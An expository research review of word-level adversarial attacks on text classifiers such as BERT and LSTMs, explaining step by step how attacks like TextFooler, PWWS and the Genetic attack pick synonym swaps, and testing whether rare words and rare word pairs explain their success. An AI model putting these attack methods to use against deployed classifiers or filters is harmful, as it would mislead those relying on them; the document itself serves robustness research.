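# Why word-level adversarial attacks on language models succeed: the role of rare words, rare n-grams and skewed word frequency

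## What is a word-level attack, and what counts as a rare word or sequence?

A text classifier is a program that assigns each text a label from a fixed set, such as positive or negative for a film review. An adversarial attack on a classifier alters a text so that the program's label changes but a human reader's would not. Some attacks misspell words and others paraphrase whole sentences. A word-level attack swaps a few words for near-synonyms. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2021) report in *Efficient Combinatorial Optimization for Word-level Adversarial Textual Attack* that swapping words has drawn more research than misspelling or paraphrase. They point out that misspellings often spoil the grammar and that paraphrases tend to stray from the original.

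Replacing one word with a near-synonym can reverse a classifier's prediction. In an example from *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), a sentiment classifier rated "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with 99% confidence, but rated it negative with 100% confidence when "spotless" replaced "perfect". *Less is More* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) looks for an explanation in frequency. Some words and sequences of words are much rarer than others in a model's training text, and the model may handle the rare ones badly.

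Most of the direct evidence on this idea dates from 2020 to 2024 and concerns classifiers that are small by today's standards. Four kinds appear repeatedly. A CNN (convolutional neural network) scans a text through short windows of words, and an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) processes it one word at a time. BERT and RoBERTa, in the versions discussed here, are transformers with a little over 100 million parameters. Their developers pre-trained them on large amounts of general text, and researchers then fine-tune them on the classification task.

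### The parts of an attack

The model under attack is called the victim model. For each word in the text, the attack compiles a list of allowed substitutes, called the candidate set. A search procedure then tries combinations of substitutes by submitting altered texts to the victim model and recording how its confidence changes. The attack succeeds if the model's predicted label changes, and fails if it first runs out of words to try, rounds of search or permitted changes.

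Most of these attacks are black-box, meaning the attacker knows nothing about the model's internals and sees only a label and a confidence score for each text submitted. A white-box attack also uses the internals.

The search is needed because there are too many combinations to test them all. If a review has 20 words and each has five candidate replacements, every position has six options, counting the original word, and the review has 6^20, or roughly 3.7 quadrillion, possible versions. Liu and colleagues treat choosing among them as an optimization problem of a kind known to be NP-hard in general, meaning that nobody has an efficient method guaranteed to find the best answer. In practice, attacks accept a good answer that they can find quickly.

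### A greedy attack on one review

The simplest searches are greedy, meaning that they take the most damaging option at each step and do not revisit earlier choices. *Is BERT Really Robust?* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2019) introduced TextFooler, an attack that works this way. One of the paper's examples is a one-line film review that an LSTM had correctly labelled negative: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality."

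The attack begins by ranking the words. It deletes each one in turn, submits what is left, and notes how far the model's confidence in the correct label falls. That fall is the word's saliency:

saliency(w) = P(correct label | full text) − P(correct label | text without w)

If the model's confidence in "negative" fell from 0.95 to 0.70 when "contrived" was deleted (invented figures), the saliency of "contrived" would be 0.25. If deleting a word is enough to change the label, TextFooler also adds the rise in confidence for the wrong label to the word's score. It then removes stop words such as "the" from the list of words to replace, because replacing them would break the grammar.

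Next it takes the most salient word, gathers up to 50 near-synonyms, and keeps those with the same part of speech. It tries each one in the sentence, discards any that change the sentence's meaning too much by an automatic measure, and submits the rest to the model. If any of them change the label, the attack picks the one closest in meaning to the original and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the swap that most lowers confidence in the correct label, if any lowers it, and moves to the next word on the list.

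The attack replaced "contrived" with "engineered", "situations" with "circumstances" and "totally" with "fully", which changed the LSTM's predicted label. TextFooler stops as soon as the label changes, so the first two swaps it made cannot have been enough on their own. Because it stops this early, the attacked texts are often only just past the boundary between two labels.

Over a test set of such one-line reviews, TextFooler cut the LSTM's accuracy from 80.7% to 3.1%, altering 14.9% of the words and submitting 126 texts per review on average. The 3.1% is the accuracy under attack. The attack success rate is the share of texts the model originally classified correctly that the attack makes it misclassify, here (80.7 − 3.1) / 80.7, or about 96%. A stronger attack has a lower accuracy under attack and a higher success rate, and papers differ in which measure they report.

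Much of the attack's success depends on the ranking. When Jin and colleagues had the attack choose positions at random but change the same share of words, BERT's accuracy on these reviews fell only from 86.0% to 68.3%. With the ranking, it fell to 11.5%. Explaining why attacks succeed therefore means considering which words they remove as well as which they insert.

### Seven attacks and three datasets

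A handful of attacks account for most of the evidence, and they differ mainly in where their substitutes come from and how they search.

PWWS, short for probability weighted word saliency, takes its substitutes from WordNet, a hand-built database that lists the synonyms of English words. *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) adds a rule for names. The attack replaces a name with the most frequent name of the same type among those absent from texts with the correct label. WordNet's synonym lists are short, and for many words they are empty. *Word-level Textual Adversarial Attacking as Combinatorial Optimization* (Zang, Qi and colleagues, 2019) instead uses HowNet, which describes more than 100,000 English and Chinese words using about 2,000 minimal units of meaning, called sememes. Its attack, PSO, lets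 one word replace another if a sense of the first has the same sememes as a sense of the second.

TextFooler and the Genetic attack from *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) use word embeddings to find synonyms. Embeddings represent each word as a point in space so that words used in similar contexts lie close together. Raw embeddings also place "good" near "bad", because the two occur in similar contexts. Counter-fitting adjusts the positions so that a word's nearest neighbours are mostly synonyms. The Genetic attack takes at most eight neighbours and keeps the four that a language model scores as most plausible in the surrounding sentence.

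BAE gets its substitutes from BERT, a masked language model, which means it is trained to fill in blanks. These substitutes fit their context well, but Garg and Ramakrishnan (2020) note that BERT may fill the blank in "the food was ___" with "bad" where the original had "good". They filter the suggestions by sentence similarity to limit this.

HotFlip, the white-box attack in the group, uses the model's gradients, which give the rate at which the error would grow under each possible change, to estimate the most damaging swap without running the model on every candidate. In *HotFlip*, Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) designed it for single characters and then adapted it to words, requiring each substitute to have an embedding similarity above 0.8 to the original word and the same part of speech. Such rules can affect an attack's success as much as the search method does. Under them, HotFlip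 fooled a CNN on only 41 sentences, 2% of those the model had classified correctly, with one or two swaps each.

PWWS, TextFooler and BAE all search greedily. TextFooler and BAE choose each substitute based on the text as it stands after earlier swaps, while PWWS chooses the best substitute for every position based on the original text. PWWS then makes the swaps in order of the damage each does, weighted by the saliency of the replaced word, starting with the largest. To compute saliency, PWWS sets a word to "unknown", whereas TextFooler and BAE delete it.

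The Genetic attack keeps a population of 60 altered versions of the text and scores each by the model's confidence in the wrong label. To make a new version, it takes each word at random from one of two high-scoring parents, then swaps one more word. On film reviews, it runs for at most 20 generations and changes at most 20% of the words. The method is still in use. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) describes a genetic search that also tries to limit the number of replaced words. Particle swarm optimization (PSO) also keeps a population, but it moves each version towards both that version's own best form so far and the best form found by any member of the swarm.

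LocalSearch, by Liu and colleagues, is a search method that works with any source of substitutes. Suppose the original sentence is "I love this movie", the candidates are "like" and "favor" for "love" and "film" and "picture" for "movie", and the current version is "I like this movie". LocalSearch can add a swap ("film" for "movie"), undo one (back to "love") or exchange one ("favor" for "like"), and it makes whichever single change helps the attack most. A version that can only add swaps is a plain greedy search, and Liu and colleagues found that it succeeded less often.

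| Attack | Source of substitutes | Search method |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic | Counter-fitted embeddings, filtered by a language model | Genetic algorithm |
| PWWS | WordNet synonyms; same-type names | Greedy, by saliency and damage |
| TextFooler | Counter-fitted embeddings | Greedy, by saliency |
| PSO | HowNet sememes | Particle swarm |
| LocalSearch | Any of these sources | Local search (add, undo, exchange) |
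| HotFlip | Embedding neighbours | Gradient-guided beam search, which keeps several partial solutions at once |
| BAE | BERT as masked language model | Greedy, by saliency |

Apart from PWWS's rule for names, none of these attacks uses word frequency. If attacked texts contain rarer words, that is a by-product of either the search for replacements that damage the model's performance or the lists that supply those replacements.

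The texts come mostly from three public datasets. IMDb has 50,000 film reviews labelled positive or negative, split evenly between training and testing, with an average length of more than 200 words. AG News has 120,000 training and 7,600 test items in four categories (world, sports, business, and science and technology), averaging 43 words by Jin and colleagues' count. SST-2, the two-label version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, contains single sentences from film reviews, about 17 words long. Its training set comes in two sizes. Zang and colleagues list 6,920 sentences, while Mozes, Stenetorp and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency-Guided Word Substitutions for Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples*, list 67,349 items, the size of the release that also includes labelled phrases cut from the sentences. These phrases repeat words from their parent sentences, so word counts from the two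 versions are not directly comparable.

Text length affects how hard an attack is. A 200-word IMDb review has many more places to swap a word than a 17-word SST-2 sentence, so attack success rates on the two datasets are not directly comparable.

### Rare words and rare sequences

Some substitutes are rare words by any definition. In an example from Mozes and colleagues, PWWS changed "a smart sweet and playful romantic comedy" to an "impertinent odoriferous and playful" one, and RoBERTa's prediction changed from positive with 99.9% confidence to negative with 56.3%. The altered phrase may not mean the same thing as the original. In the TextFooler example, "engineered", "circumstances" and "fully" are ordinary English words, but "engineered circumstances" is an odd pairing that critics hardly ever use in place of "contrived situations".

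The frequency hypothesis covers sequences as well as words. An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so a single word is a 1-gram and "contrived situations" is a 2-gram. Swapping one word in the middle of a text replaces two 2-grams and three 3-grams. Even a common substitute can therefore leave the text with sequences that never appeared in the training data.

Frequency here means training-set frequency, which is how often a word or n-gram occurs in the data used to train the victim model for its task. A word absent from those data is out-of-vocabulary. A word-level CNN or LSTM typically replaces every out-of-vocabulary word with the same "unknown" symbol, so it can't distinguish one from another. BERT and RoBERTa instead split unfamiliar words into smaller pieces, and they are pretrained on billions of words of general text before fine-tuning. For these two models, training-set frequency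 is at best a partial measure of exposure, because a word that never occurs in IMDb's training half may have occurred often in the pretraining text.

### Zipf's law and the two frequency scales

Word frequencies are extremely uneven and follow a pattern called Zipf's law. In a large body of text, a word's frequency is roughly proportional to 1 divided by its rank, where the most frequent word has rank 1. The tenth most frequent word therefore occurs about a tenth as often as the first, and the thousandth occurs about a thousandth as often.

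If a collection of 6 million words, about the size of IMDb's training set, contained 100,000 different words and followed Zipf's law exactly, its most common word would occur about 500,000 times.

| Rank of word | Occurrences | Natural log of count | Zipf scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500,000 | 13.1 | 7.9 |
| 10 | 50,000 | 10.8 | 6.9 |
| 100 | 5,000 | 8.5 | 5.9 |
| 1,000 | 500 | 6.2 | 4.9 |
| 10,000 | 50 | 3.9 | 3.9 |
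| 100,000 | 5 | 1.6 | 2.9 |

In this collection, the 100 most frequent words make up 43% of the text. The 90,000 least frequent words, nine-tenths of the vocabulary, make up 19% and occur about 13 times each on average. A model trained on the collection gets half a million examples of one word and a dozen of most others. Lu and colleagues stress that the imbalance extends to sequences. There are so many more possible 2-grams than words that most 2-grams never occur.

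Word counts can range from five to half a million, so researchers take logarithms. Mozes and colleagues use the natural logarithm of a word's count in the training set. On that scale, a difference of 1 means that one word is about 2.7 times as frequent as the other, and a difference of 2.3 means it is ten times as frequent. The same word will have a higher value in a larger training set.

The Zipf scale, from reading research, removes most of that dependence. *The Children and Young People's Books Lexicon (CYP-LEX)* defines it as the base-10 logarithm of a word's frequency per billion words, so each point is a tenfold difference in frequency. A value of 3 corresponds to one occurrence per million words, 4 to one per 100,000 and 6 to one per 1,000; function words such as "the" reach about 7. Because zero has no logarithm, researchers usually add 1 to every count so that unseen words also get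 a value. According to *Word frequency and contextual diversity measures for Singapore English*, a word that never occurs in a corpus of 31 million words then gets a Zipf value of 1.50. A larger corpus would give it a lower value, so the bottom of the scale reflects the size of the corpus more than anything about the word.

To judge whether a gap in frequency is large, several studies use Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by their pooled standard deviation:

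d = (mean of group A − mean of group B) / pooled standard deviation

If replaced words had an average log count of 6, substitutes had an average of 4, and both groups had a standard deviation of 2, Cohen's d would be 1. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a moderate one and 0.8 a large one. If both groups follow bell curves of equal width, a d of 0.8 means that a randomly picked replaced word is more frequent than a randomly picked substitute about 71% of the time, and less frequent the other 29%. At d = 0.2, the replaced word is more frequent about 56% of the time.

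### The frequency hypothesis and its three claims

Lu and colleagues hypothesize that words and n-grams are distributed so unevenly in training data that a model trained on them becomes unstable when it processes the rarer sequences, and that word-level attacks succeed by exploiting this instability. The hypothesis is attractive because it would explain with one mechanism why attacks with quite different substitutes and search methods all work. But it combines three claims that need different evidence.

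One claim is that attacks make texts rarer, meaning that the words and n-grams of an attacked text appear less often in the training set than those of the original. Counting them is enough to check this.

Another claim is that the rarity of the new wording itself causes the model to change its answer. Counting rare words in successful attacks cannot establish this, because attacks also remove the words the model relies on most, and a rare substitute may be a worse synonym than a common one. Either of these could cause the change instead. A fair test needs substitutes that differ only in frequency.

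The remaining claim is that models are unstable on rare sequences because their training data contain so few of them. This could be false even if rare wording does cause errors. For instance, BERT and RoBERTa split an uncommon word into fragments, and the model might handle those fragments badly no matter how many training examples contained the word. The direct test is to train the model on more of the rare sequences, keeping the rest of the training the same, and then attack it again.

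## Do successful attacks make the words and sequences of a text rarer?

Successful attacks make the words and sequences of a text rarer, according to both of the main published counts. Mozes and colleagues compared the words that attacks remove with the words they insert. Lu and colleagues compared whole texts before and after an attack, counting sequences of up to four words. Both studied small classifiers. The measured size of the effect depends a good deal on the dataset and the counting method.

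### Replaced words and their substitutes

Mozes and colleagues attacked RoBERTa, a CNN and an LSTM on 2,000 random IMDb test reviews and all 1,821 SST-2 test sentences. They used the Genetic attack, PWWS and two simple baselines. They excluded attacks that misspell words because misspellings are usually out-of-vocabulary, so those attacks would predictably make words rarer. RoBERTa labels 93.4% of IMDb test reviews correctly, but its accuracy was 47.7% under Genetic and 41.0% under PWWS. The LSTM's accuracy was below 2% under both.

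An earlier version of the paper, with BERT in place of RoBERTa, spells out how Mozes and colleagues score a word:

φ(w) = ln(1 + number of times w occurs in the training set)

A word that never occurs in the training set therefore scores 0. One of their examples is the SST-2 sentence "A clever blend of fact and fiction". The Genetic attack replaced "fact", which scores 4.83 (about 124 occurrences), with "fait", which scores 0. PWWS replaced "clever" (about 256 occurrences) with "ingenious" (about 34). It then replaced "blend" and "fiction" with "blending" and "fabrication", neither of which occurs in the training set.

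The table gives the average scores from the final version of the paper. The last two columns leave out the substitutes that never occur in the training set.

| Dataset | Model | Attack | Replaced words | All substitutes | Cohen's d | Seen substitutes only | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb | RoBERTa | Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 4.0 | 1.2 |
| IMDb | RoBERTa | PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 0.9 |
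| IMDb | CNN | Genetic | 6.3 | 3.5 | 1.3 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| IMDb | CNN | PWWS | 6.7 | 4.0 | 1.1 | 4.5 | 1.0 |
| IMDb | LSTM | Genetic | 6.2 | 3.1 | 1.6 | 3.3 | 1.5 |
| IMDb | LSTM | PWWS | 6.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 | 3.7 | 1.3 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | Genetic | 4.4 | 1.9 | 1.2 | 3.6 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | RoBERTa | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.0 | 0.4 |
| SST-2 | CNN | Genetic | 4.3 | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 0.6 |
| SST-2 | CNN | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 | 0.6 |
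| SST-2 | LSTM | Genetic | 4.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 0.8 |
| SST-2 | LSTM | PWWS | 4.8 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 3.7 | 0.6 |

The substitutes are rarer than the words they replace in every row. With all substitutes included, every Cohen's d is above 0.8, the threshold for a large effect. For the Genetic attack on RoBERTa with IMDb, the gap in natural-log frequency is 2.8, so a typical replaced word occurred about 16 times as often as a typical substitute. The ratio is about 22 for the attack on the LSTM.

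Most of this gap comes from the rarity of the substitutes, though the attacks also replace slightly more common words than average. The earlier version of the paper gives the average for all the words an attack was allowed to replace, which makes the comparison possible. In IMDb reviews, the words the Genetic attack was allowed to replace averaged 6.1, those it replaced when attacking BERT averaged 6.5, and their substitutes averaged 3.6. The corresponding averages for PWWS were 6.5, 6.9 and 4.6.

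### How much of the gap comes from unseen words

Leaving out the unseen substitutes hardly changes the result on IMDb but changes it a lot on SST-2, where Cohen's d for RoBERTa under the Genetic attack drops from 1.2 to 0.4, less than a moderate effect. Because unseen words score 0, the averages with and without them also imply what share of the substitutes were unseen. For the Genetic attack, the share was about 47% in the RoBERTa experiment on SST-2 (1 − 1.9/3.6) and about 8% on IMDb. For PWWS, it was roughly 28% on SST-2 and 12% on IMDb.

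SST-2 has much less training text than IMDb, so more synonyms are missing from it. For SST-2, Mozes and colleagues also doubled the Genetic attack's limit on the distance between the embeddings of a word and its substitute, because the attack did poorly with the usual limit. The higher limit may have let in more unusual words.

Excluding unseen words makes the comparison a strict test, because it removes the rarest substitutes. The gap that remains on SST-2 therefore supports the finding. Still, most of the SST-2 gap depends on words with a training-set count of zero, which is hard to interpret for BERT and RoBERTa because both were pre-trained on other text. In another example from the earlier version, the Genetic attack changed "weird wacky and wonderful" to "weird loony and resplendent", and BERT's prediction went from positive with 99.98% confidence to negative with 93.28%. Neither "loony"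 nor "resplendent" occurs in the SST-2 training set, but BERT's pre-training data very probably contained both.

Mozes and colleagues also computed Bayes factors. Here, a Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the two groups differ in average frequency, divided by its probability if they do not. By convention, a factor over 100 is extreme evidence of a difference. For these two attacks, the factors range from above 10^55 to above 10^5182. Factors this large rule out chance, but they don't measure the size of the gap, because they also grow with the number of swaps. The smallest, above 10^55, is for the Genetic attack on RoBERTa with SST-2 when unseen words are left out, where d is only 0.4. The factors probably also overstate the evidence, because the attacks repeat many of the same swaps.

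People also tend to choose rarer words when they write adversarial examples by hand. *Identifying Human Strategies for Generating Word-Level Adversarial Examples* (2022) compares four automated attacks with crowdworkers who made their own substitutions. On average, both the crowdworkers and each of the four attacks replaced words with less frequent ones, for example replacing "annoying" with "galling". The paper cites a 2021 study by Hauser and colleagues for the same tendency in automated attacks.

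Altered text is not always rarer than the original. *Identifying Adversarial Sentences by Analyzing Text Complexity* (2019) describes machine-altered text whose words are slightly more common than those of the human original, such as "responses" (19 million occurrences) in place of "reactions" (7 million). But those counts come from a huge collection of web pages, not from a victim model's training set. The altered text also favours "is" over "'s" and "the" over "a". The Genetic attack and TextFooler don't change such function words, so this looks like a different kind of rewriting from a synonym swap.

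### Counting sequences

Word counts miss any oddity in how words combine. Lu and colleagues therefore score a text by the average frequency of its n-grams:

Φₙ(text) = [φ(g₁) + φ(g₂) + … + φ(gₘ)] / m, with m = L − n + 1

Here L is the number of words in the text, g₁ to gₘ are its n-grams in order, and φ(g) is now the plain number of times that g occurs in the training set, with no logarithm. An altered text then gets one of three labels for each value of n:

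- n-FD (descend) if Φₙ(altered) < Φₙ(original)
- n-FA (ascend) if Φₙ(altered) > Φₙ(original)
- n-FC (constant) if Φₙ(altered) = Φₙ(original)

Replacing one word with another does not change the number of n-grams, so the label depends only on whether the new n-grams have a lower total count than the ones they replaced.

Lu and colleagues illustrate this with two Genetic attacks on a 16-word sentence from a film review, which begins "it's hard to imagine" and ends "will be impressed by this tired retread". One attack replaced "hard", which has a count of 139, with "challenging", which has a count of 16. This lowered the average count over the 16 words by 123/16, or about 7.7, so the altered text is 1-FD.

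In the other attack, "stunning", which occurs 22 times in the training set, replaced "impressed", which occurs 6 times. This raised the text's average word frequency by exactly 1, so the text is 1-FA, an exception to the rule. But the swap also removed the pairs "be impressed", which occurs once in the training set, and "impressed by", which occurs four times. Their replacements, "be stunning" and "stunning by", never occur. The total frequency of the sentence's 15 pairs therefore fell by 5 and the average by 5/15, or about 0.33, so the same text is also 2-FD, which fits the rule.

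A word pair can be rare because of broken grammar as well as unusual vocabulary. In the example, "Children will be stunning by this tired retread" is ungrammatical, and "stunning by" is missing from the training set mainly because hardly anyone would write it. Sensitivity to grammar helps pair counts catch more attacks, but a model that fails on such a sentence may be failing because the sentence is garbled.

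### The share of attacked texts that become rarer

For their main count, Lu and colleagues ran six attacks (Genetic, PWWS, TextFooler, PSO, LocalSearch and HotFlip) against a CNN, an LSTM and BERT, using 1,000 randomly selected test texts from IMDb and AG News. They counted only successful attacks, whereas Mozes and colleagues included all the words that an attack replaced. The shares below are plain averages over the 36 combinations of attack, model and dataset.

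| n | n-FD (rarer) | n-FA (commoner) | n-FC (unchanged) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91.27% | 7.98% | 0.75% |
| 2 | 93.51% | 3.92% | 2.58% |
| 3 | 87.29% | 2.17% | 10.55% |
| 4 | 72.56% | 1.21% | 26.24% |

Lu and colleagues conclude that word pairs best explain the attacks, because 2-FD covers the largest share of them. With single words, about 8% of successful attacks made the words more common. With runs of three or four words, some attacks left the frequency unchanged (n-FC). In 97% of n-FC cases, on average, neither the original n-grams nor the new ones occur in the training set, so the count stays at zero. The training sets contained only 20,000 IMDb reviews and 10,000 AG News items, so most four-word runs in a new text will be absent from them even before an attack.

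The case for pairs is weaker than the table suggests. Their lead over single words is only 2.2 percentage points, and their lead over longer runs depends on counting unchanged texts as failures. Among texts whose frequency changed, the share that became rarer rises with n, from 92.0% for single words to 96.0% for pairs, 97.6% for three-word runs and 98.4% for four-word runs. The high share for four-word runs is almost automatic, because a four-word run that occurs in the training set is usually part of a familiar phrase, and changing any word in it nearly always produces a run that does not occur there.

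A high share of n-FD texts does not prove that frequency explains the attacks. Lu and colleagues point out that if n is as large as the length of the text, any substitution counts as n-FD. This holds for a text taken from the training set, because the original occurs there at least once and the altered version usually does not. They also say they cannot explain why word pairs work best, and they note that some successful attacks are still 2-FA.

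### Differences between attacks

The appendix to an earlier version of the paper shows some variation within the overall shares. For each attack, the table gives the average, lowest and highest of the six results from the three models and two datasets.

| Attack | 1-FD, average | 1-FD, range | 2-FD, average | 2-FD, range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 94.7% | 93.1–96.8% | 95.8% | 94.6–96.7% |
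| Genetic | 94.5% | 93.7–96.1% | 95.3% | 94.6–96.6% |
| PSO | 93.0% | 91.6–94.7% | 94.4% | 93.2–95.5% |
| LocalSearch | 92.8% | 90.5–93.8% | 94.5% | 92.8–96.1% |
| PWWS | 88.8% | 83.0–91.8% | 91.6% | 88.4–94.2% |
| HotFlip | 83.8% | 63.3–93.4% | 89.6% | 78.1–94.2% |

Four of the six attacks behave almost identically, although they use two sources of synonyms and four search methods. The share for PWWS is a little lower. Mozes and colleagues likewise found a smaller frequency gap for PWWS than for the Genetic attack on every model and dataset. PWWS's preference for frequent names may be part of the reason, since it can easily raise the average. Its lowest share (83.0%, against the LSTM) is on AG News, where names are very common.

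HotFlip is the outlier. Against the LSTM on IMDb, only 63.3% of its successful texts were 1-FD, while 29.8% had more common words than before and 6.9% were unchanged. Measured by word pairs, the n-FD share rises to 78.1%, and 14.5% of the texts still have more common pairs than before. The embeddings that supply HotFlip's substitutes cannot be the whole cause, because TextFooler uses the same kind and reached 93.7% against the same model on the same dataset. HotFlip's share also depends on the model, since it was 93.4% against the CNN on IMDb. HotFlip is the only one of the six attacks that uses the model's gradients. An attacker with access to gradients can evidently find a fair number of damaging swaps that make a text's words no rarer, at least against this LSTM.

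### The trouble with averaging raw counts

The percentages do not show that one very common word can decide the label for a whole text. This can happen because Φₙ averages raw counts and word frequencies are so skewed.

In an invented example, an attack replaces all ten words of a short text. One word occurs 20,000 times in the training set, and its substitute occurs 2,000 times. The other nine words occur 100 times each, and their substitutes occur 600 times each.

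| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The common word | 20,000 | 2,000 | −18,000 |
| Each of the other nine | 100 | 600 | +500 |
| Average count | 2,090 | 740 | −1,350 |
| Average natural log of count | 5.1 | 6.5 | +1.4 |

Nine of the ten words are now six times as common as the ones they replaced. But the average count has fallen by almost two-thirds, because the one loss of 18,000 is larger than the nine gains, which total 4,500. The text is therefore 1-FD. The average of the logarithms rises instead, because a tenfold fall changes a logarithm by the same amount whether the word started at 20,000 or at 200.

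The imbalance in the example is plausible, although real attacks do not replace every word. For the Genetic attack on RoBERTa with IMDb, Mozes and colleagues report an average log count of 6.5 for replaced words, with a standard deviation of 2.0. A word one standard deviation below that average occurs about 90 times, and a word one standard deviation above it about 4,900 times. Replacing one word of the more frequent kind can therefore change the average raw count more than replacing fifty of the rarer kind.

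The distortion can go in either direction. If an attack inserts one very common word and several rare ones, the text may count as 1-FA, so some of the 8% of texts that supposedly became more common may contain many rare substitutes. Word pairs can be affected too. Replacing "movie" in "this movie" removes what must be one of the most common pairs in film reviews, and that loss can outweigh every other change the attack made.

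The labels also don't reflect how far the average moved. In the "stunning" example, the 2-FD label depends on a total of five occurrences in the training set, but it counts as much toward the 93.51% as a fall of many thousands would.

None of this makes it likely that the result for single words is an artefact. Mozes and colleagues averaged logarithms, so no single common word could dominate their figures, and they found rarer substitutes in every combination they tried. But they analysed only single words, so their work provides no similar check on the figures for pairs, which Lu and colleagues rely on most.

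## Would almost any synonym swap make a text rarer?

Replacing words with near-synonyms usually lowers a text's word frequency even when nobody is attacking a model, so a high count of rarer texts after an attack is weaker evidence of a preference for rare words than it seems. The count should be compared with a base rate, the share of texts that would become rarer if the swaps were chosen without regard to the victim model. If random swaps made 90% of texts rarer, an attack that made 91% rarer would show almost no preference for rare words.

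Even a synonym swap chosen at random is likely to make a text rarer. The replaced word comes from running text, where a word's chance of appearing is proportional to its frequency. The substitute comes from a dictionary or a set of embeddings, which lists each word once, however often people use it. For example, film critics write "good" far more often than "commendable", so their reviews offer far more chances to replace "good" with "commendable" than the reverse.

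### A toy model

We can roughly estimate how strong this effect can be with a crude model in which the V words of a vocabulary are ranked from most common (rank 1) to rarest (rank V) and the text follows Zipf's law exactly. A word picked at random from the text then has rank r with probability 1/(rH), where H = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/V. Dividing by H makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now pick the substitute from the whole vocabulary, giving every word the same chance. Since V − r words are rarer than the word of rank r, the substitute is rarer with probability (V − r)/V, or 1 − r/V. Multiplying the two probabilities and adding up over all ranks gives:

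P(substitute is rarer) = Σ [1/(rH)] × (1 − r/V) = Σ 1/(rH) − Σ 1/(HV) = 1 − 1/H

The first sum equals 1 because it covers every possible replaced word. The second adds V copies of 1/(HV), which makes 1/H.

For a vocabulary of 50,000 words, H is 11.397 and the probability is about 91%. Vocabulary size has little effect, since 5,000 words give 89% and 500,000 give 93%. In the 50,000-word model, the rarer half of the vocabulary makes up only 6% of the text. The other 94% comes from the more common half, and a random substitute for one of those words is more likely than not to be rarer.

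The result is very close to the 91.27% of successful attacks that Lu and colleagues labelled 1-FD, but this proves nothing. Real synonyms are not drawn uniformly from the vocabulary, and attacks do not choose the words they replace in proportion to frequency. The two figures also measure different things, since the model gives a probability for one swap and the published figure is a share of whole texts, most of which probably contain several swaps.

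The model's result also depends on which words can be replaced. Several attacks skip stop words, which are among the most common words in English. Leaving the 150 most common words out of both draws lowers the probability to about 83%. It shrinks the average fall in frequency much more, from 4.7 to 1.9 on the natural-log scale, so a typical substitute is about 7 times rarer than the word it replaces instead of about 110 times rarer. An attack that skips stop words should therefore show a smaller fall than a procedure that replaces any word it can, even if neither selects for rare substitutes.

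### Random swaps within real synonym lists

Evidence from real synonym lists comes from a field with no victim model at all. Steganography is the practice of hiding messages, and one method hides them in the choice between synonyms. Given the pair "rebuke" and "reproof", the sender writes "rebuke" to encode a 0 and "reproof" to encode a 1. The message decides which word appears, so the choice is effectively random. Xiang, Sun and colleagues (2012), in *Linguistic steganalysis using the features derived from synonym frequency*, worked out what this does to a text. For a set of two synonyms, their equation reduces to:

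share of commoner word afterwards = (1 − r) × share before + r/2

Here r is the fraction of the text's synonyms that carry part of a message. Suppose that writers use the more common word of a pair 90 times in 100 (an invented figure) and that every occurrence carries one bit, so r = 1. Random bits change half of the 90 common words (45) to the rare one and half of the 10 rare words (5) to the common one, so 90% of the swaps produce a rarer word.

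In a two-word set, the base rate therefore equals the more common word's share of the pair's use, which is always at least half. This is a better guide than the toy model because it takes the substitute from a list of synonyms, not from the whole language. Two-word sets are also typical of this method; the sets in one tool that Xiang and colleagues studied averaged 2.32 words.

The resulting shift is large enough to reveal that a text contains a hidden message. Xiang and colleagues ranked the words in each synonym set by their frequency in the 100-million-word British National Corpus. They trained a classifier to separate altered from unaltered texts based only on how often words of each rank appeared. They tested it on texts from a collection of 5,622, ranging from single chapters to whole books.

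For three tools that ignore word frequency, the classifier scored above 0.999 when every synonym carried part of a message, and between 0.84 and 0.87 when only a quarter of them did. The score is roughly the chance that the classifier rates a random altered text as more suspicious than a random unaltered one, so guessing would give 0.5. Texts this long contain many synonyms, which makes a small tendency easy to detect, so a single film review would be harder to judge. Still, random swaps alone produced the kind of shift that the attack studies report.

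### Random swaps against real classifiers

Mozes and colleagues ran two baselines alongside the Genetic attack and PWWS. Both baselines pick words to replace at random. The random baseline replaces each word with a random WordNet synonym, while the prioritised baseline uses the synonym that most changes the model's confidence in the correct label. The baselines and the Genetic attack may replace at most 20% of a text's words. PWWS has no such limit because it replaces few words anyway.

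The table shows results for RoBERTa on IMDb, with word frequencies on the natural-log scale. Without swaps, the model's accuracy on the test set is 93.4%.

| Method | Replaced words | Substitutes | Cohen's d | Accuracy after swaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 7.6 | 3.4 | 1.6 | 87.3% |
| Prioritised | 7.6 | 3.6 | 1.5 | 41.5% |
| Genetic | 6.5 | 3.7 | 1.3 | 47.7% |
| PWWS | 6.9 | 4.4 | 1.0 | 41.0% |

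Random swaps lower word frequency the most and do the least damage, while the reverse is true of PWWS. For bell curves of equal width, these effect sizes mean that a replaced word would be more common than a substitute 87% of the time for random swaps and 76% for PWWS. The large effect sizes that Mozes and colleagues found for real attacks are therefore no larger than choosing WordNet synonyms at random would produce, and in this experiment they are smaller.

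On SST-2, random swaps again show the largest fall (d = 1.4) and reduce RoBERTa's accuracy from 94.9% to 87.2%. PWWS again shows the smallest fall (d = 0.9) and reduces accuracy to 57.4%. A smaller fall does not always go with more damage, though, because Genetic shows a larger fall than PWWS (d = 1.2) and reduces accuracy further, to 40.8%.

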